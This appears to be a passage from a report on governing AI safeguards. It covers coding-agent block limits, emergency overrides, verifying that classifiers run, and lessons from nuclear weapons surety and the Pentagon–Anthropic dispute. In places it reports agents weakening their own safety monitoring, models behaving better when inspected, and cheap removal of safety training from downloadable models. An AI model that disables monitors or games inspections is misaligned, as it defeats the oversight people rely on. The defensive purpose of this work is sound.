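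A defender therefore needs a second option. One is OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, though a team that wants it as a backup should settle eligibility, waiting time and conditions with OpenAI before an incident. Another is a downloaded model run on the company's own computers, which Hugging Face turned to in the case Talos described.

### When a coding agent stops for a person

Claude Code's auto mode hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the two limits detect different problems. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, and if errors are independent, the chance that the classifier wrongly blocks three particular actions in a row is about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same legitimate job, and a person can tell which. The limit of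 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked attempts with harmless actions and so never reaches three in a row.

An unattended agent shuts down at either limit, so the safeguard fails closed. This is sensible for most programming, because someone can restart the job in the morning, but it suits a security emergency less well. An agent that stops at 3 a.m. may have disconnected four of five infected servers and left the intruder on the last one. Anyone who uses an agent for such work should have a person on call to take over and plan the steps so that stopping halfway does not make matters worse.

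Anthropic is more lenient when a helper agent finishes its part of a job. If the classifier finds something suspicious in the helper's record, it only adds a warning to the results. The main agent can then continue with work that may be compromised. A team handling sensitive data might prefer the main agent to stop in this case too.

### A four-hour emergency and a three-day approval

Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital group's network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the security team thinks it has four hours before the intruder reaches the backups. The team's usual AI model refuses to analyse the hostile code. The group's rules also forbid its AI agent to disconnect servers without a manager's approval, and the manager is asleep. The team applies for vetted access, which takes three days to be granted.

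Approval takes three days, but the team has only four hours. Even a one-day approval would come 20 hours too late, so the hospital has to do the slow part of the approval in advance.

| What to arrange | In this example |
|---|---|
| Enrolled people | Five named responders whose vetted access already works |
| Narrow scope | Analyse hostile code and disconnect listed servers, but delete nothing and leave patient monitors alone |
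| Second approver | Another enrolled responder, never the person asking |
| Time limit | Four hours, after which the extra powers end automatically |
| Record | Who asked, why, and every action taken, in a log that neither the responders nor the agent can alter |
| Later review | Someone outside the team reads the log within three working days |

With these arrangements, a responder could ask for the override at 2.10 and get a colleague's approval by 2.20. The model could then start on the hostile code while the agent disconnected the first server, with more than three and a half hours left. At 6.20 the extra powers would end unless two people approved a new request.

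The second approver stops one tired or dishonest person from acting alone, but also makes the override harder to use. If each responder has a 70% chance of answering the phone at that hour, at least two people on a list of three will answer only 78% of the time. A list of five raises this to 97%. Each added name also gives an intruder another account to steal, so the list should not grow much longer.

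The hospital could use the Minuteman timer on nights when only one person answers. The request would go to all five responders and take effect after 30 minutes unless one of them objected. The timer should apply only to disconnecting servers, because staff can reconnect them later. The alerts should go to personal phones, since an intruder who controls the hospital's email could hide them and the request would take effect without anyone having a chance to object.

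The narrow scope also limits the damage if the intruder steals the override. With two responders' accounts, the intruder could cause disruption by disconnecting servers, but could not use the override to delete patient records. The hospital should also rehearse twice a year with the real accounts to find expired access and people who have left. Enrolment should lapse every year, so that nobody inherits emergency powers the way General Power did.

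### Signs that an override has become normal practice

A rising number of overrides is the easiest warning to spot, but judging it requires knowing how often real emergencies usually occur. If a company averages one real emergency a month, chance alone would produce four or more in a month only about 2% of the time. Four overrides in a month would therefore deserve a closer look, though a wave of attacks could explain them. Twelve overrides in a month with no recorded incident would be much harder to excuse.

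The log can also show a problem when the total number of overrides is steady. Overrides that cluster on Friday afternoons probably have more to do with deadlines than emergencies. If people keep renewing a four-hour override as soon as it ends, they have made it permanent. A second approver who agrees within seconds and has never refused may have stopped reading the requests, and a reviewer learns nothing from a request whose only stated reason is "urgent". It is also a bad sign if staff write the override into the plan for a routine job, or if the reviews have stopped.

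The company should first find out which legitimate job keeps requiring the override, because making the override harder to get may push people back to borrowed passwords. If the agent needs the override every week to restart the same server, the company can give the agent permanent permission to restart that server and nothing else.

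## Deciding who may loosen a safeguard and checking that it is on

Suppose a safeguard on a coding agent costs the team that uses it $2,000 a month in lost work. Without it, there would be a one in 100 chance each month of an accident costing $1 million, so the safeguard saves $10,000 a month on average. If customers would bear nine-tenths of the damage, the team's share of that saving is only $1,000. The team would therefore save money by turning the safeguard off, even though the team and its customers together would lose money.

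A safety officer can make the opposite mistake. If the company would blame the officer for an accident but not for lost work, the officer has a reason to keep a safeguard that costs the team $50,000 a month. A company can guard against both mistakes by letting people loosen a safeguard only when someone who bears its cost and someone who doesn't both agree.

### Two departments, one weapon

The United States divides responsibility for nuclear surety in a similar way. The Department of Defense has custody of a weapon for most of its life, while the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds it and transports it to and from the military. The two departments share responsibility for preventing accidents and for the connection between the weapon and its aircraft or missile. In 1983 both secretaries signed a memorandum that committed their departments to judge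 safety, security and control jointly. An officer who wants a weapon ready sooner therefore has to deal with engineers who don't report to the Pentagon.

Joint review is older than the memorandum. Stevens dates the Air Force's safety study group to 1957–58 and says such studies became a standard process in 1960. The studies covered the whole weapon system, including its operators, and members who disagreed could record a minority opinion. A written dissent gives later reviewers a specific objection to check and makes it harder for officials to claim that nobody warned them.

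By 1976 Sandia was also contributing to an annual nuclear safety report to the president. The president is the only official with authority over both departments, so they can escalate a disagreement only to the president.

Stevens thought the civilian agencies brought continuity, because military officers and political appointees change jobs often, while weapons engineers may stay for a whole career. The W69 warhead stayed on alert bombers for sixteen years after Sandia warned about it, longer than most officers would have held any post that dealt with it.

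That delay also shows the arrangement's main weakness, which is that Sandia could object but could not take a missile off an aircraft. The Pentagon acted only after Congress and the press took an interest. The civilian managers at Sandia also had a reason to dislike late safety changes, because, as Stevens writes, Sandia treated its delivery dates as absolute requirements.

### What inspections missed

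On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours, until a ground crew at Barksdale looked more closely.

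Several groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but each apparently relied on the group before it. A member of the aircrew inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those were the dummies. Air Force investigators concluded that both bases had come to follow weapons-handling standards less closely.

Special handling rules protect a weapon only if people believe it is nuclear. Once the airmen believed the missiles were dummies, they had no reason to call the guards or apply the two-person rule. A company can make the same mistake if its strictest safeguards apply only to databases that someone has labelled "live". Those safeguards would not apply to an agent working on a live database labelled "test".

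In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass.

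These officers worked under a programme that screens people for nuclear duties with background investigations, medical checks and interviews, and re-evaluates them periodically. Such screening can exclude an unreliable person, but it can't correct a promotion system that rewards reliable people for cheating. The test scores also became useless to inspectors, because a crew could score 100% either by knowing the procedures or by having the answers.

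Inspectors discovered neither problem. A ground crew found the warheads, and investigators looking into drug use found test answers on officers' phones. Inspectors usually see records, scores and people who know they are being watched, none of which shows how a crew works on an ordinary night. The second department's help was also limited, because its engineers judged designs and rules while the Air Force supervised the daily work.

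There are more records of minor incidents. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear weapons incidents from 2009 to 2013, about 300 a year. They ranged from broken handling equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. The total is a poor measure of danger because it mixes faulty equipment with deliberate rule-breaking, and because a unit that reports everything will look worse than one that hides its mistakes. The intentional violations should be counted separately because they show which rules crews thought were not worth following.

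Mock attacks are harder to prepare for with paperwork. The Defense Department runs mock attacks called "force-on-force" exercises, in which one team tries to get past the guards, and combines the results with engineering assessments.

### Developer, customer or state

An AI system's developer, its customer or a government could decide when to loosen a safeguard. The arrangement resembles assertive control if the developer decides and delegative control if the customer does.

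| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has tested the model and seen how it fails | Blocks work it does not understand, or loosens a safeguard to win sales |
| Customer | Understands the job and what a delay costs | Loosens safeguards under deadline pressure when outsiders bear the risk |
| State | Can protect people who are neither buyer nor seller | Acts slowly, and may itself be a customer |

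Each party should make the decisions it is best placed to make. A hospital can decide which of its servers an agent may restart, because it will suffer if the choice is wrong. It should not be able to switch off a safeguard against building biological weapons, since the victims would mostly be people outside the hospital. The developer can control that safeguard, but a government or an independent body should check it, because the developer loses sales whenever the safeguard turns a customer away.

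This division fails when the state is the customer. A government that buys an AI system is burdened by its safeguards and also has legal powers over the company that set them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) became a national-security case.

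From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were a procedural safeguard that existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, so it had no direct way to check whether the Department was following the limits.

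In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits.

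Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Department's best argument rests on the always requirement. An armed force cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that might withhold a function during a war, and elected officials, not a company, answer for military decisions. Thayer (2026) wrote in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department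 would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, the proposed emergency override depended on someone at the company answering the phone, which would be a serious flaw in wartime.

The Department also worried about later versions of Claude, because it would have to keep replacing the model to stay current and Anthropic would train each replacement. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Department could also point to false blocks in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

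Anthropic's best argument is that an AI system can be bad at a task even when the task is lawful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company had stated its limits openly in the contract and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

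The evidence on sabotage also favoured Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it, and that the Department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

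An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The question may have been innocent, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have had trouble knowing whether it was a warning.

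Each position also leaves one party to judge its own case. "All lawful uses" would let the operator decide whether Claude is fit for any task the law allows. Anthropic's limits let the developer decide, and a reliability limit that was right in 2025 could become an excuse if nobody retests the model. A joint study group like the nuclear one could have tested Claude on simulated targeting tasks and recorded any dissent. The argument over surveillance belongs with Congress instead, because it is about what Americans should allow their government to do.

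### Two rulings under two laws

The Department made separate designations under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and the courts have reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
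| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law. Lin accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But it held that the Department did not have to show a bad motive under the broader one. It was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and might do so in ways that denied the military a function it needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. The majority's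 reading is more worrying for anyone who builds safeguards, since almost any safeguard denies someone a function.

The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A Department spokesman said the decision "completely validates" the Department's position, while Anthropic pointed out that another court had held the parallel designation unlawful (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

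On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. However the court rules, neither law specifies who should decide whether an AI model is reliable enough for a weapon.

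### When the developer bears the cost

Developers sometimes accept the cost of a safeguard themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic won an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million and refused to drop its last two limits seven months later. The company then gave the appeals court evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, might be cancelled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

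Such a refusal is better evidence of commitment than a promise to be careful, because it puts money at risk. A developer could also hold back a new model until its filters against misuse improve, and give up sales while it waits. Unless it hands the decision to someone else, it will have to judge when the filters are good enough while it is losing sales. It could make the pause more credible by publishing the catch rate and false-block rate the filters must meet before release, and letting an outside tester measure both.

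### Finding out whether a safeguard is on

A safeguard may not be running even when everyone has agreed to keep it. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to its chatbot to prevent wrong answers about how and where to vote, and an outside tester finds that many answers are still wrong. The developer replies that the safeguard may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which connects other companies' software to the model. The tester says that the answers on the developer's own website were just as bad.

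If the developer is right, the safeguard has a gap, and voters who use the chatbot through another company's app may be less protected than those on the developer's own site. If the safeguard was on for the website tests, the similar results suggest it did little to prevent wrong answers. More testing for wrong answers can't distinguish these explanations unless someone also knows whether the safeguard ran for each answer.

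A company can find out whether its classifier is checking every action it should by comparing its servers' log of agent actions with the classifier's record of verdicts. Suppose the servers log one million actions in a week, of which 200,000 are file reads that the classifier is meant to skip. The classifier should then have recorded 800,000 verdicts. If it recorded 740,000, then 60,000 actions went unchecked, even though the settings page could have shown the classifier as "on" all week. Sorting the unchecked actions by route may show that most came from one customer's app or a forgotten overnight job.

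The records have to be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. A disabled monitor can't report that it is off, so a separate system should count the monitor's verdicts and raise an alarm when they stop arriving.

Counting verdicts shows that the classifier ran, but not that it would stop anything. To check that it would, a tester can plant dangerous actions, such as an attempt to delete a fake customer database, on every route that agents use. If a working classifier normally catches 89% of such actions, as it did in Anthropic's planted-command study, it will miss about one in nine, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. If the tests are independent, a working classifier would miss three in a row only about once in 750 times, so after three straight misses the tester should assume that the safeguard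 is off or broken on that route.

Someone outside the team that uses the agent should run these tests, and the team should not know when they will come. With weekly tests, a sudden failure goes undetected for three or four days on average. Where a day's exposure could be disastrous, the company should test every few hours and after each change to the model, the classifier or the settings.

### Five measures to review

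A regular review needs only a few figures, as long as somebody looks at them together.

| Measure | What to count | Bad trend |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of actions needing a check that received one, by route | It falls, especially on live systems |
| Override rate | Overrides each month, next to the number of real emergencies | It climbs while emergencies do not |
| False blocks | Share of harmless actions stopped, from a sample that people have reviewed | It rises, or falls along with coverage |
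| Planted-test catch rate | Share of planted dangerous actions stopped, by route | It falls, particularly after an update |
| Time from incident to report | Hours from the harmful action to the first report outside the team | It lengthens, or reports stop coming |

Some of these trends are easy to misread. Fewer false blocks usually means that the classifier has improved, but it can also mean that the people it blocked most have stopped using the system. A month without incident reports may mean that nothing went wrong, or that the team has learned that people get in trouble for reporting. Reviewers should also look at how each incident was discovered, because if customers keep finding problems before the company does, its monitoring is missing them.

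Here are two quarters of invented figures for one company.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92% | 78% |
| Overrides per month | 3 | 3 |
| False blocks | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Planted-test catch rate | 88% | 89% |
| Typical time to report | 6 hours | 30 hours |

Protection, which is coverage multiplied by catch rate, has dropped from 81% to 69%. A manager who saw only the middle three rows would miss this and be pleased, because false blocks have halved and the classifier catches as much as before. Most likely, a team with many false blocks has moved its agents to a route without the classifier. This would also explain the slower reports, since nobody hears about harm on that route until a customer complains. The reviewer should find that team and fix whatever was blocking its work before ordering it back to the classifier.

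Small changes in the catch rate may be due to chance. With 50 planted tests a quarter, a measured rate of 89% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the reviewer could not be sure that a fall to 82% was real. With 400 tests, the margin is about three points. Coverage is easier to measure precisely because the company can count every action instead of sampling.

The company should decide in advance what each bad trend will trigger, while nobody has a deadline at stake. For example, if coverage on live systems falls below 90%, the team could lose permission to run agents overnight until coverage recovers. The figures and any written objections from reviewers should go to an executive who can enforce that rule and does not manage the team.

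## Checking whether a nuclear method fits an AI system

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. That record is the most obvious reason for an AI developer to copy nuclear methods, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, and some methods that work for warheads are unsuitable for coding agents.

### What the accident record proves

The Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Some accounts, including Blair's, give that number for 1950 to 1968, but those dates belong to a separate study for Sandia, which found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents, according to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013).

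If the 32 accidents count as independent trials, a record of no nuclear explosions is still consistent with a rate of up to about 9% per accident. But the journalist Eric Schlosser told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The official list, reprinted in Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), includes a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two capsules of nuclear material but no bomb. If only the other 16 accidents count as trials, the upper bound rises to about 17%, far above Walske's limit of one in a million.

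The list also depends on who compiles it. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the official total rose from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. They point out that the list omits four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. Schlosser found that it also omits an accident at Lakenheath in England in January 1961, when a fighter dropped its fuel tanks on the runway and the burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate.

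Schlosser also obtained the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, an internal file from October 1967 that lists about 1,000 events in ten years, many of them trivial. The longer list doesn't make the absence of explosions stronger evidence of safety. No explosions in 1,000 events puts the rate below about 0.3% per event, compared with 9% for 32 events, but both limits allow about three explosions in total. However anyone defines an accident, the clean record rules out only conditions that would have caused more than about three explosions on average. If conditions had been bad enough to cause one on average, the country would still have had a 37% chance of seeing none.

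### Luck or engineering

The Defense Department emphasized that no weapon had produced even a partial nuclear explosion "despite the very severe stresses" of these accidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been even more confident when weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside entered service, calling the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive.

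Crews did handle some accidents with discipline. In December 1964, the part of a Minuteman missile that held the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of a silo in South Dakota. A Sandia report published by the National Security Archive (2022) found that a careless recovery could have caused a serious mishap. The technicians took special care to keep static and other electricity away from the warhead.

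Schlosser credits the engineers and the armed forces, but thinks "sheer luck" also played a large part. Scott Sagan was similarly uneasy in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how complex organisations handle nuclear weapons. He argued that hidden faults can combine in ways nobody foresees, and that an organisation afraid of blame learns little from its near misses.

The 1961 crash in North Carolina is the strongest evidence that luck helped prevent a nuclear explosion. After three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed or operated, a single switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. Schlosser says that other switches of the same kind later proved defective. Even a switch that fails once in 100 times would very likely have worked that day, so one success is poor evidence that the switch was reliable enough.

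Better evidence would come from how each accident ended. If engineering deserves most of the credit, investigators should usually find several independent safeguards intact afterwards, and identical parts should pass later tests. If luck deserves more, they should find weapons saved by one doubtful part or a quick fire crew. It also matters whether reports of near misses reached the people who could fix the weapons. Peurifoy and Stevens, for example, did not see the 1967 file until Schlosser showed it to them.

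On this evidence, luck mattered a lot in the 1950s and 1960s. There is a stronger case that engineering, rather than luck, prevents accidents in weapons with stronglinks and weaklinks, because engineers can test how those parts behave in a fire. The absence of listed accidents since 1980 adds less to that case than it might seem, because the Air Force had already stopped keeping armed bombers in the air and later took its bombers off alert altogether. Stevens himself wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

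The same history supports a more hopeful claim that governments will give up some readiness for safety, although safety was not the only benefit. The United States put working codes in its missile launch centres, but this came with a large cut in crews. It also ended the flights of armed bombers in 1968, which the Defense Department attributed to the accidents, the rising cost, and new missiles that had taken over the bombers' most urgent work. An AI company may also find a safeguard easier to accept once the work it blocks has become less valuable.

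A developer therefore has to judge each nuclear method by how it works, because the clean record cannot show which methods deserve the credit.

### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against failed policies and make bold proposals thinkable, despite the common objection that the two technologies are too different. On this view, learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, since a match and a mismatch both count as successes. Someone choosing a safeguard needs to know whether the nuclear method fits their AI system.

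*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 specialists discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They found it "informative and incomplete". Governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development, so participants doubted that anyone could copy the nuclear treaty system. The report suggests starting with smaller steps, such as better testing, shared incident reports and voluntary red lines. The main objection is that voluntary limits hold only while the parties want them to. The report mentions the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began when the Pentagon, a customer with great legal power, no longer accepted two such limits.

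Much of this literature is about whether armed forces should use AI in nuclear command, which is a separate question. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for keeping a person in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have authority to start a launch. Experts disagree about less extreme uses. Austin Long of MIT, in an essay for the Federation, expects AI to increase the risk of a false alarm only modestly. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is more worried. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, and Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

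Those arguments are about which jobs AI should do in one very unusual organisation. Some of the reasoning also applies to how a hospital should restrain its coding agent, but it does not settle that question.

### Five methods against five differences

Five differences between warheads and AI systems affect whether a method transfers. Here "barriers" means built-in limits such as sandboxes and narrow permissions.

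| Difference | Survives | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI works all day | Barriers | Codes, numerical criteria, inspection | Two-person approval of routine actions |
| A user's intent is often unclear | Barriers, inspection | Two-person approval, numerical criteria | Codes that do not name the action |
| The model changes every few months | Codes, barriers and two-person approval outside the model | Numerical criteria | One-off inspection |
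| Customers can switch or copy models | Codes, barriers and two-person approval on the customer's own systems | Numerical criteria, inspection | Codes inside a downloadable model |
| An agent can act on its own safeguards | Codes the agent cannot reach | Barriers, two-person approval, inspection | Numerical criteria that assume random faults |

### Constant use

A nuclear weapon sits unused almost all the time, so a slow safeguard causes little inconvenience. Even so, the military used different locks for weapons in storage and weapons on alert. According to Blair, crews cleared the locks on stored bombs when they loaded them onto alert bombers, and relied instead on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. An AI agent that works all day is like a weapon that is always on alert. If it needed a code for every action, its users would soon leave the code permanently entered.

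Two-person approval has the same problem. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that need checking, and two people spend 15 seconds each on every one. That takes about 83 hours of work a day, or roughly ten full-time staff. If only ten actions a day need approval, two people can spend two minutes each on every one, for a combined 40 minutes of work. Codes and second approvers therefore suit rare, severe actions, while barriers can cover every action because repeated use does not make them less reliable.

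Numerical criteria have to account for how many actions the system takes, and inspection has to continue between visits. Constant use also means that a developer usually finds out the same day if an agent stops working. Weapons engineers never had this advantage, and the Navy could not tell from daily service that many of its W47 warheads would be duds.

### Unclear instructions

A missile crew has to decide whether a launch order is genuine, but not what the president meant by it. A coding agent's safeguard often has to decide both, and Lin warns that judging intent is inherently risky for AI because nobody has a clear correct answer to check the judgment against. Barriers avoid this problem because they work without judging intent.

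A code shows that somebody approved a request. If a manager enters a valid code for "clean up the old records", the agent may still delete the wrong ones. The code works better if it authorizes one exact action, such as deleting 4,200 named records from one table, and stops being valid if the agent changes the list.

Two-person approval needs the same precision. The National Security Archive describes a switch on American bombers that required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb. Both people knew exactly what would happen next. Two managers who read the same vague request may misinterpret it in the same way, so they should see the list of records instead of the request.

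Numerical criteria are hard to apply to harms that depend on consent. If reviewers disagree about whether the user authorised an action in one case out of 100, their verdicts can't confirm that the system meets a limit of one unauthorised action in a million. A developer can reserve the strictest limits for harms that are easier to recognise, such as a password being sent outside the company. Inspection still works for harms that depend on consent because an inspector can ask users afterwards what they meant, though the damage may already be done.

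Lin also offers a checklist for finding less risky uses of AI in nuclear work, and much of it applies elsewhere. The stakes should be low, people should have time to review the output, and there should be a correct answer to compare it with. Users should be able to carry on without the AI, and something independent of it should limit the worst outcome. Lin favours uses with a close commercial equivalent, and thinks a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets.

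The strongest objection is that one missing condition can outweigh all the others. A hospital should not let an agent tidy its patient records if the agent could destroy the only copy, even if the agent has a commercial equivalent, its output can be checked and there is plenty of time for review. For severe harms, the independent limit on the worst outcome should be compulsory.

### Models that keep changing

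A warhead's design can stay the same for decades, but a new AI model may behave differently in ways nobody asked for. Participants at the Federation's meeting described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and thought this made general certification difficult. They preferred repeated tests that involve engineers and operators and examine the people and the AI together.

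Safeguards outside the model hold up best when a company replaces the model. A database that requires a code will still require it, and a rule that two people must approve a payment will still apply. But the approvers will have to relearn what the agent tends to get wrong.

Even if the numerical limit stays the same, each new model needs new evidence that it meets that limit. Suppose a team can devise 300 new attacks every three months, and a new model arrives just as the team finishes. If every attack fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% for each model. After ten years the team will have run 12,000 attacks, enough to support a limit of 0.025% if the model had never changed, but it can still claim only 1% for the current one. This is a reason to rely more on outside barriers and to inspect again at every release. It doesn't justify relaxing the limit, which Khlaaf and West accuse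 AI companies of doing.

### Models that anyone can copy

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon only has to delay an unauthorized user. Blair writes that the government rates each type of lock by how long someone would need to get around it. The delay is useful because it gives the owner time to try to recover a stolen weapon. That reason doesn't apply to a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recover it.

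Safety training in downloadable models has also been cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from 2023, for less than $200 in computing. Another team removed a model's safety training with about 100 examples. Researchers have done the same to a closed model through its provider's customisation service, but a provider can shut that service. A code built into a downloadable model therefore would not stop anyone willing to alter the model.

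The lock should go on whatever the model might damage. A bank's payment system that requires a code from a second employee will stop an unauthorised transfer whichever model requests it, and a database that blocks mass deletions works the same way. Numerical criteria and inspection have to extend to the customer's copy of the model, because the developer's test results are weak evidence about a copy that someone has altered or connected to new tools.

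These measures protect only the systems that have them, so some writers would also control who gets the models or the chips that train them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) supports export controls on sensitive capabilities, since models spread easily after release while nuclear weapons need rare materials. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that limits on access can reduce some extreme risks, but warns that governments could use chip controls to monitor legitimate researchers, hurt commercial rivals or punish political opponents. There is also no obvious amount of computing power at which controls should begin. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote for the Federation, notes that inspectors can define in advance how much plutonium is enough to matter, whereas a model's danger depends on its data, design and training as well as on computing power.

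Lin doubts that rival states could enforce a ban on military uses of AI and calls such agreements "fundamentally unverifiable", because an inspector cannot easily tell what a computer is doing. In the best reply, which Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could manage the problem if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods early. Lin's doubt applies much less to a company's own safeguards, because the company can give an outside inspector its logs and a test account.

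### Agents that can reach their own safeguards

Unlike lightning striking a warhead, an AI agent trying to finish its job might search for a gap in the barrier meant to stop it. OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring. The closest nuclear counterpart to an agent is therefore a crew member, who knows the equipment and has physical access to it.

Weapons engineers had to deal with this threat. A safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one by tampering with the metal shields around its circuits. According to the National Security Archive, the Navy proposed a remedy, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission and Walske both considered it inadequate. The Navy then had to spend millions of dollars changing equipment and procedures across the fleet. Independent inspection carries over to AI if the inspectors look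 for ways to defeat the safeguard and have enough authority to reject a weak repair. They also need to disguise some of their tests, because a model may detect an inspection and behave better during it.

In 1961, Stevens also feared that the military's manuals would help someone misuse the weapons because they explained them so thoroughly. He recommended leaving out unnecessary details and giving the manuals to fewer people. A company can likewise keep its classifier's instructions, alarm settings and approval codes out of any folder the agent can read.

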